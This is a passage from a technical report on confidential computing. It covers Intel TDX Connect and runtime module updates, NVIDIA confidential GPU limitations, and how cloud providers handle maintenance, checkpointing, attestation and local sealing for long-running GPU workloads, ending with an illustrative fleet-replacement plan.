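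The alternative is to let a trusted device access the TD's private memory directly. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), an industry standard, defines how a VM accepts such a device, while hardware encrypts the link between the device and the processor. AMD's version is SEV-TIO, and AMD likewise requires a way for the VM to establish trust in a device before it joins the VM's trust boundary. In the *TDX Connect Architecture Specification*, Intel (2025) describes its own version:

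1. The hypervisor has the TDX module open an authenticated session with the device. The module generates link keys and installs them in the device and in the processor's port.
2. The TD asks for the device, and the device locks its configuration.
3. The hypervisor gives the TD the device's certificates, signed measurements and configuration report. The TDX module has stored hashes of these, so the TD can detect any changes.
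4. If the TD accepts the device, it approves access in both directions, and the device starts work.

The TD can also request new measurements and include its own random number, which shows that the device has just signed them.

With a bounce buffer, the driver inside the VM has the session keys, so a migration would carry them to a host where no GPU has the matching keys. With TDX Connect, the keys belong to the connection between the host and the physical device. Several TDs can each use part of one device over that same connection, so the connection could not move with just one of them.

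A destination host can save some time by connecting to its own GPU before the trust domain (TD) arrives. A draft interface specification for TDX Connect (Intel, 2025) requires a working session and an encrypted link before a device can be given to a TD. The TD itself still has to check and accept the GPU.

### Why a TD must give up a trusted device first

A TD cannot complete its export while a trusted device is attached. Intel's June 2026 migration reference requires the host to detach all such devices before the TDX module will pause the TD. The module also will not export the memory pages through which a TD controls a device.

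The reference is less clear about whether the host must detach the device even earlier. The function that starts an export can return an error about attached devices, but its list of preconditions does not mention them. The timing matters because the GPU is idle once detached. In the earlier example of a TD with 64 GB of memory, detaching at the start would idle the GPU for the whole half-minute transfer, while detaching just before the pause would idle it for much less time, plus the time the destination needs to attach another GPU.

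The June reference also includes functions for hibernating a TD. These use the same pause, so an attached device would apparently block hibernation too.

While a trusted device is attached, the TDX module also prevents the hypervisor from blocking any of the TD's pages. An Intel engineer, Xu Yilun (2025), in *[RFC PATCH 19/30] vfio/pci*, explained that if a host could remove a page's mapping and suppress the resulting error, the device's write would fail but the TD would proceed as if it had succeeded.

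This restriction probably explains why TDs that use TDX Connect can migrate only by non-blocking export, which was still unreleased in April 2026.

The host can detach a device at any time without the TD's consent, and Intel lists migration among the reasons for doing so. The TD loses any data that existed only on the device. It also should not trust the hypervisor's report that the device has been detached. Intel advises the TD to check with the TDX module before reusing the memory involved, because a device that is still attached could read or change it.

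Detaching the GPU can help the TD detect a move, because the TD has to accept any new trusted device before using it. If the new device's certificate differs from the previous one, the TD can ask the relying party to attest the whole system again. A different certificate doesn't prove that the TD has moved, because the host may only have replaced a faulty GPU.

These procedures may change. The architecture specification dates from June 2025, and Intel was still circulating a draft interface for a simplified version of TDX Connect in September 2026.

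### What NVIDIA supports in confidential mode

NVIDIA offers live migration for some ordinary VMs. According to a reply on the company's behalf in *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, an undated thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confidential mode does not support it because a malicious operator could move a customer's data to their own machine. NVIDIA is investigating the feature, according to the same reply.

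Another obstacle is that NVIDIA's confidential modes use passthrough, which gives a VM a whole physical GPU to itself. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* rules out live migration for any VM that uses passthrough. The ordinary VMs that NVIDIA can migrate use vGPU, in which software on the host divides a GPU among VMs.

Suspending a VM and resuming it later is also a vGPU feature. According to NVIDIA, suspending saves the entire VM to disk, including the state of the GPU. No equivalent appears to be documented for confidential VMs, and NVIDIA's *Platform Support* page for an early release of its confidential containers excludes vGPU.

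CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, has a checkpointing tool that copies a program's GPU state into ordinary memory and restores it later. The user who started the forum thread tried the tool in confidential mode and got the error "operation not supported". The person who replied treated the question as a feature request. If the tool worked in that mode, a VM might get around these limits by using it to empty the GPU, migrating without the GPU and reloading the state into another one at the destination.

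| Function | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Live migration | With vGPU, but not with passthrough | Not supported |
| Suspend and resume | With vGPU | No documented support |
| CUDA checkpointing | Available | Fails with an error |

Checkpointing can fail in other circumstances too. In *Running cuda-checkpoint on SGLang fails on H200, but succeeds on H100*, a user reports that cuda-checkpoint worked with the SGLang inference server on an H100 but not on an H200, although both are Hopper GPUs. The report does not mention confidential mode.

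Even if NVIDIA added checkpointing to confidential mode, the move would still be slow. A GPU with 80 GB of memory could add 80 GB to the VM's transfer. Sending it would take another 26 seconds at the 3.1 GB/s of the earlier example, and the program could not use a GPU during that time.

NVIDIA does not appear to have announced support for any of these functions in confidential mode on GPUs newer than Blackwell.

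### Machines with several GPUs

NVIDIA's August 2025 release supports two arrangements for Hopper GPUs. A confidential VM can have a single GPU, and several such VMs can run on one server. In the other arrangement, called Protected PCIe, one VM can have eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. This mode encrypts data between the VM and the GPUs, but not data that the GPUs send each other over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections.

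In Protected PCIe mode, NVIDIA supports only VMs that have all eight GPUs and all four switches, and attestation covers all 12 devices. To restart such a VM elsewhere, a provider needs a server on which all 12 are free, and the customer has to check each of them. The provider also cannot take one faulty GPU out of service and leave the VM with seven.

The same release allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM. Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, and a forum user later reported in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that confidential systems with eight B200 GPUs were working with driver version 590. According to NVIDIA's more recent *Release Notes* for confidential containers, several GPUs are supported only if they are all assigned to one confidential VM.

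### Saving the work instead of the machine

The customer can avoid moving the GPU's state by saving the application's data instead. An application checkpoint contains what the program needs to rebuild its state on another GPU, such as model weights and its position in the training data. It does not contain the driver's records or session keys. The procedure has six steps:

1. The program finishes its current step and copies the necessary data from the GPU to the VM's private memory.
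2. The VM encrypts this checkpoint and writes it to storage.
3. The host shuts down the VM and releases the GPU.
4. The host starts a new VM with another GPU, and the VM and GPU set up new session keys.
5. The customer's key service checks attestation evidence from both the CPU and the GPU.
6. If both are acceptable, the service releases the checkpoint key, and the VM decrypts the data and loads it onto the GPU.

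The checkpoint key must not depend on the old processor, and the key service needs the same safeguards against rollback and cloning as it does for a hibernation image.

The service must check the CPU and GPU together because two valid reports do not show that the devices are connected. A hostile host could run the VM on one server and supply a report from a GPU on another. One solution is for software inside the VM to attest the GPU over the encrypted session between the VM and GPU, then put a hash of the result in the 64 free bytes of the VM's report. The VM's measurements must cover that software, or the host could replace it with a program that approves any GPU.

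NVIDIA's confidential containers include a protocol for a key broker, a service that releases keys to machines that pass attestation. A customer could use it for the last two steps, but the application would still have to create and load its own checkpoints.

Some VMs need this procedure even if their servers never need maintenance. Protected PCIe does not support changing the encryption keys while the VM runs. Each GPU also has a limited supply of AES-GCM nonces, which must not be reused, and NVIDIA warns that the application will crash when they run out. Restarting the VM fixes both problems. In the August 2025 release, Blackwell GPUs could not change their keys during use either.

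### What inference and training lose

An inference server answers requests with a finished model, so its weights do not change. To replace the server, the customer stops sending it new requests and lets it finish the ones it has. The new server loads the original weights from encrypted storage. It does not have the old server's cache of intermediate results, but it can recompute them from the text of each conversation. If the provider has a spare GPU, the customer can start the new server first and avoid an outage.

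A training job changes its weights at every step, so a sudden stop loses the work done since the last checkpoint. Apparently no one has published measurements of how long either kind of workload takes to restart on confidential GPUs. Intel's documentation page lists an April 2026 study of TDX with NVIDIA's H100, but it covers inference overhead.

In a hypothetical example, a model has 10 billion parameters and runs on a VM with eight GPUs. Storage transfers 2 GB/s, and starting and attesting a new VM takes five minutes. An inference server loads 2 bytes per parameter, or 20 GB. A training checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 140 GB, because it also includes a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages that guide later weight updates. The training job saves a checkpoint every hour.

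| | Inference server | Training, with warning | Training, without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a final checkpoint | Not needed | 70 s | Not possible |
| Start and attest the new VM | 300 s | 300 s | 300 s |
| Load the data | 10 s | 70 s | 70 s |
| Repeat lost work, on average | None | None | 1,800 s |
| Total | 5 min 10 s | 7 min 20 s | 36 min 10 s |

With eight GPUs, the training job loses about one GPU-hour with warning and nearly five without it. The loss is larger if the job uses several VMs, because the GPUs usually have to exchange results at every step and all of them wait for the missing ones. With eight such VMs, the job would lose almost 39 GPU-hours if one were replaced without warning.

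Saving more often reduces the lost work, but training may have to pause for each save. If a save takes S seconds, the job saves every T seconds and sudden stops occur every M seconds on average, the fraction of time lost is approximately:

S/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the average amount of work to repeat. Their sum is smallest when T = √(2SM). If a save takes 70 seconds and the job stops suddenly once a week, the best interval is about two and a half hours, which wastes 1.5% of the job's time. Saving hourly would waste 2.2%, and saving daily would waste 7.2%. Planned maintenance does not count as a sudden stop if the provider gives the job enough warning to save first.

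## How cloud providers maintain hosts under long-lived confidential workloads

Most confidential VMs in public clouds still have to stop when their host needs maintenance. Advance notice ranges from none to about four weeks, depending on the provider and the type of VM. In the earlier training example, advance warning cut the loss from 36 minutes to about 7.

### Which VMs move and which ones stop

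| Provider and VM type | During host maintenance | Notice | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, SEV on N2D and C3D | Moves live | Not needed | August 2026 |
| Google, SEV on C2D | Stops and restarts | None | August 2026 |
| Google, SEV-SNP on N2D | Stops and restarts | 1 hour | August 2026 |
| Google, TDX on C3 and C4 (C4 in preview) | Stops and restarts | 7 days | August 2026 |
| Google, GPU machines | Stops, and can restart automatically | Some | 2026 |
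| Azure, TDX v6 series | Live migration being rolled out | About 4 weeks for planned reboots | June 2026 |
| Azure, other confidential VMs | No live migration | About 4 weeks for planned reboots | April 2026 |
| Azure, GPU machines (N series) | No memory-preserving pause | About 4 weeks for planned reboots | Undated |
| AWS, SEV-SNP on shared servers | Customer must stop or restart it | 14 days | Undated |
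| AWS, GPU machines | Not among the listed SEV-SNP types | | Undated |

Google Cloud live-migrates a confidential VM only if it uses AMD's original SEV, runs on a suitable machine type and was created after 15 January 2024. N2D machines are suitable, and C3D machines probably are too, since *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026) reported in July that live migration had become generally available on C3D. In summer 2026, one version of Google's documentation named only N2D, while Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* named both. SEV lacks SEV-SNP's protection against replayed memory, so Google customers must choose between uninterrupted operation and the stronger protection of SEV-SNP or TDX.

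By default, VMs that cannot migrate restart automatically after maintenance. If a host fails without warning, Google waits up to 330 seconds before it tries to restart an unresponsive VM, and customers can reduce this to 90 seconds. Customers who rent a whole server can choose a four-hour window for maintenance.

In April 2026, Microsoft's *About Azure confidential VMs* still listed live migration as unsupported. In June, Microsoft unveiled Confidential Live Migration, which about 20 Intel engineers in Israel had developed on top of TDX. *Intel Israel and Microsoft Remove a Key Limitation in Secured Cloud* (Schwiger, 2026) reported that Microsoft was rolling it out across four series of TDX VMs. A week later, the CC Summit (2026) programme described a Microsoft session that would "look ahead to live migration" and demonstrate it. Microsoft's November list of improvements to the same four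 series does not mention live migration. Customers should therefore confirm that the feature is available for their VM series and region before relying on it.

Petri's *Confidential Live Migration Enables Secure Azure VM Transfers without Reboots* describes a procedure much like Intel's, including a policy check on the destination. Neither Petri nor Schwiger explains who writes the policy or whether customers can inspect it, which is what a relying party most needs to know. A key service that rejects every TDX report with the MIGRATABLE bit set would lock out VMs that use live migration unless it changed that rule.

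For other updates, Microsoft can often pause an Azure VM in place, according to its documentation for Azure in China. The pause usually lasts less than 10 seconds, but occasionally about 30. The documentation excludes the N series, which contains the GPU machines. It does not exclude the confidential series by name, but Petri reports that critical patches have often forced confidential VMs to restart. When a planned update needs a reboot, Microsoft typically gives customers four weeks to start it themselves. Data on a VM's local disks may not survive if its series does not support live migration.

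AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances* tells customers with a VM on a shared server to stop or restart it within the 14 days, which moves it to another host. AWS signs reports from shared servers with a key that does not identify the chip, so customers cannot tell from the new report which machine the VM has moved to. On a Dedicated Host, a server reserved for one customer, the report is signed with the chip's own key.

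No provider appears to offer memory snapshots of confidential VMs, and AWS does not support hibernation for SEV-SNP. Disk snapshots are more widely available, but Azure supports only crash-consistent ones for confidential VMs, according to the backup company Commvault. These capture the disk as if the power had failed. In April, Microsoft also listed Azure Backup and Azure Site Recovery as unsupported. Google suggests that applications save their work to Cloud Storage or a second disk before maintenance and reload it afterwards.

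### Replacing the TDX module under running VMs

Some fixes do not require a VM to move or restart. In a TD-preserving update, which Linux developers call a runtime update, the host replaces the TDX module while the TDs' memory stays in place. Intel (2026) describes the sequence in its base specification for the module:

1. The hypervisor tells the current module to shut down. The module leaves "handoff data", which its successor needs in order to take over the existing TDs.
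2. A separate protected program, the persistent SEAM loader, installs the new module without erasing the handoff data.
3. The new module initialises itself and then each processor core.
4. The module loads the handoff data, and the TDs can run again.

If the hypervisor chooses an ordinary reload instead, the loader erases the old module completely and the TDs are lost.

TDs must pause during a TDX module update because no module is available to serve them. The simplest way to guarantee this in Linux is to halt normal work on all processor cores (Gao, 2025, *Runtime TDX Module update support*). If the update fails, perhaps because an administrator chose an incompatible image, every TD on the host terminates and the host must reboot before it can run TDs again. Providers therefore have good reason to try each update on an empty server first.

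In the same discussion, Hansen (2025) quoted an exchange about an Intel warning that updating the module while a TD is being built could corrupt the TD's hash in its attestation report. Reshetova confirmed in October 2025 that Intel had not fixed this. A relying party would see an unexpected measurement and reject a good TD. Another message in *Runtime TDX Module update support* mentions an option that, if the module supports it, makes the update fail when any TD is in such a state.

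Linux developers have since added code that reloads the handoff data so that existing TDs can still run (*Restore TDX module state*, committed on 3 June 2026). Gao's patches allow updates without a reboot only if they change just the last part of the version number, such as from 1.5.16 to 1.5.24. The module also keeps a log of updates, and the host may have to reboot when the log is full, according to the Linux kernel documentation, *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*.

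AMD's in-place firmware updates leave a similar trace in attestation reports:

| Version in the report | After an update in place | After a restart on the updated host |
|---|---|---|
| TDX: module at launch | Old | New |
| TDX: module running now | New | New |
| SEV-SNP: firmware at launch | Old | New |
| SEV-SNP: firmware running now | New | New |
| SEV-SNP: version behind the signing key | Old until the provider advances it | Old until the provider advances it |
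| SEV-SNP: minimum for rollback | Old until the provider raises it | Old until the provider raises it |

Gao mentions a hypothetical tenant who stops trusting a host after each update until they have audited the new module. The tenant would have to keep requesting fresh reports to notice the updates.

On its Dedicated Hosts, AWS installs AMD firmware only when a customer reserves the server. AWS's *Enable AMD SEV-SNP for an EC2 instance* tells customers who want newer firmware to reserve a new host, stop their VMs, assign them to the new host, start them there and release the old one. The firmware does not change while a VM is running, and the customer chooses when to switch. However, this takes more work than an in-place update, and a customer who never switches keeps the old firmware.

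### Fixes that need a reboot

A new TDX module cannot fix a flaw in every part of the TCB. Intel classifies its fixes by what a host must do before attestation will show them:

| Fix | What the host must do |
|---|---|
| TDX module | Update in place, or reboot if the hypervisor does not support this |
| Some microcode | Update in place, or reboot if the hypervisor does not support this |
| Other microcode | Install a new BIOS containing the microcode and reboot |
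| Authenticated code modules, which the processor runs during startup | Install a new BIOS and fully reset the server |

Fixing the February 2026 flaws required only a new module. The previous round of fixes, in August 2025, included microcode for fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors that a host could get only through a new BIOS. Intel added those fixes to its default verification data on 12 August 2026. Since then, verifiers using the default data should treat a host as out of date if it has not rebooted with the new BIOS, even if its provider has installed every module update. Rebooting the host also means restarting its TDs, unless the provider can migrate them.

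A reboot can also undo an in-place update. The BIOS keeps its own copy of the TDX module in flash memory, and a module that Linux loads does not replace it. After a power cut, the host may therefore run an older module than before until Linux loads the newer one again. A careful provider would reload the newer module before starting any customer's TD.

### A restart as a new check

A restart interrupts the workload, but unlike live migration, it lets the relying party decide again whether to trust the VM. The key service checks the relaunched VM's report against the current minimum versions before it releases the disk key or model weights. If the VM had been running since before an update, its launch version now matches the current one. The restart also removes any hidden changes an attacker made in the old VM's memory, but not changes on its disk.

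The customer gets this benefit only if someone they trust controls the secret. In Microsoft's design for Azure, the VM produces evidence through a virtual TPM and sends it to a verifier such as Microsoft Azure Attestation. Azure Key Vault Premium or a Managed HSM, a service that keeps keys in dedicated hardware, can then act as the relying party. Asad and colleagues explain that Azure binds a disk's encryption keys to the VM's virtual TPM and lets customers manage the keys themselves or leave this to the platform. If the platform manages everything, a VM may restart without the customer learning which firmware it restarted on.

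The disadvantage is that a VM cannot start its real work unless the attestation and key services are both available. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, at least one will be down for about one in 500 restarts at random moments. The risk is higher when the same event causes both the restart and the outage. For example, a power failure can stop hundreds of VMs and the key service together, and all the VMs will request their keys when power returns. If the key service runs in a confidential VM that needs a key from the same service, neither it nor the VMs that depend on it can start work without manual help.

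### Local sealing and the freshness it gives up

Microsoft introduced local sealing on 18 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX*, it lets confidential VMs restore their encrypted state and restart during a data centre outage without depending on attestation or key management services. The feature is in preview for the four TDX v6 series.

The announcement does not explain how the key is stored or which checks protect it. *Loose SEAL*, an independent design for sealing a TD's data to one machine, runs a small SGX service alongside the TD. The service has to recognise the TD on its own processor, and then supplies a key for that TD's data. Microsoft may use another method, but any method that avoids outside services also loses the current information those services have:

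| Question at restart | With a key service | With local sealing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Does the platform meet today's minimum versions? | The service can check | Only rules set before the outage apply |
| Does the customer still want this VM to run? | The service can refuse | Nobody is asked |
| Is the disk in its latest state? | The service can compare an outside counter | An old copy may be accepted |
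| Is another copy already running? | The service can refuse the second | A clone on the same server may also get the key |

Suppose a VM seals its state on 1 March, the customer raises the minimum module version on 10 March, and the power fails on 12 March. A key service would withhold the VM's key until the host had a new enough module. With local sealing alone, the VM could restart on the old module. This may add little exposure, because the same server already held the secrets in memory on 11 March. The risk is greater if the host loads a module from its BIOS that is older than the one it ran before the failure. A sealing key tied to a minimum module version would prevent the VM from unsealing its state on that older module, but it is unclear whether Azure's key is tied to one.

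Restoring an old sealed copy does no harm if it holds only an inference server's weights, but it exposes a database to rollback. A customer could limit the damage by letting a locally restarted VM serve existing data but requiring a full check before it receives new credentials or accepts changes. That check should run as soon as the key service is reachable again.

Ubuntu confidential VMs on Azure can use a virtual TPM without saved state (Loutfi, 2023). This option suits customers who would rather have an outage than an unchecked restart.

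### An illustrative plan for a GPU inference fleet

The numbers in the following example plan are invented, but parts of the plan follow providers' published advice. A company serves an AI model for months at a time and needs 40 confidential VMs at peak, each with one GPU. As in the earlier example, a new VM takes 5 minutes 10 seconds to start, pass attestation and load the model's weights. The company gives an old VM 10 minutes to finish its requests, and the provider gives seven days' notice of maintenance.

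The company reserves three spare GPUs, two for planned replacements and one for sudden failures. It replaces VMs in pairs:

1. Two new VMs start on spare GPUs, and the key service checks the CPU and GPU evidence together.
2. If the evidence is acceptable, the service releases the key to the weights and records which VM received it.
3. The new VMs load the weights and answer a few test requests.
4. The load balancer sends new requests to them and stops sending any to the old pair.
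5. The old VMs finish their work and shut down, which frees two GPUs for the next round.

The old VMs keep serving until their replacements have passed, so a failed check causes a delay but doesn't reduce capacity. Each round takes 15 minutes 10 seconds, excluding the test requests, and replacing all 40 VMs takes 20 rounds, or just over five hours. This assumes the provider can supply maintained hosts throughout. Long notice periods save more money than fast restarts, because with only one hour's notice for the whole fleet, there would be time for three rounds and the company would need 14 spare GPUs for planned replacements instead of two.

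Google publishes notices of upcoming maintenance at a metadata address that software in the VM can query. The company uses these notices only to schedule replacements, not as security evidence. Google also lets customers simulate a maintenance event, and the company runs this simulation every month.

Even without maintenance, the company replaces every VM after 30 days. This limits the age of the last full check and renews the GPU session keys before their supply of nonces can run out. Each replacement uses an extra 15 minutes of GPU time, so 40 replacements use about 10 GPU-hours a month. The three spares take up 2,160 GPU-hours over the same period, whether or not the company uses them. Replacing every VM weekly would use only about 43 GPU-hours a month, so frequent checks add little GPU time for a company that already has spares.

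#### Minimum versions and outdated hosts

The company's key service applies its own minimum versions rather than the provider's, which Intel allows by leaving the choice of checks to whoever verifies a quote. For TDX, the service releases a key only if both the launch version and the current version meet the minimum. For an AMD host, it sets a minimum for each component. For example, after Google found a flaw in AMD's processors, Google Cloud told customers who wanted to verify the fix to check for at least version 4 of the security processor's bootloader, version 24 of the SEV-SNP firmware and version 219 of the microcode.

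When Intel or AMD discloses a serious flaw, the company follows a timetable:

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| First hour | Request fresh reports from all 40 VMs and keep them |
| Same day | Launch one test VM and see whether its host meets the new minimum |
| If the test passes | Raise the minimum for every new key release, then replace the fleet |
| After 7 days | Withdraw credentials from any VM that is still below the minimum |

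The test VM keeps the company from raising the minimum before the provider has updated any hosts. If that happened, no replacement VM would get the weights, and every failure would shrink the fleet. If the test VM fails, the company has to either keep running on hosts with a known flaw or stop the service, and it should agree in advance on how to decide. If the flaw lets a hostile host read memory, stopping may be the only way to protect weights that an attacker has not yet copied.

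Some hosts will have received the fix in place, so their VMs show a new current version but an old launch version. The company replaces these VMs too, though less urgently. It also records them as possibly exposed, because they held the weights while the flaw was present.

The company can refuse to use the provider's hardware, though it cannot retire it. If attestation reports identify the chip, the key service keeps a list of processors that have repeatedly failed and rejects them until the provider explains the failures, even if a later report looks acceptable. If the provider's signing key hides the chip's identity, as on AWS's shared servers, the company can reject reports only by version, and a replacement VM may land on the same machine.

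The company runs two copies of the key service in different regions, and neither needs a key from the other to start. If both become unreachable, VMs already running keep serving because the weights are in their memory. The company then suspends planned replacements, since a VM that shuts down during the outage cannot be replaced until the service returns.
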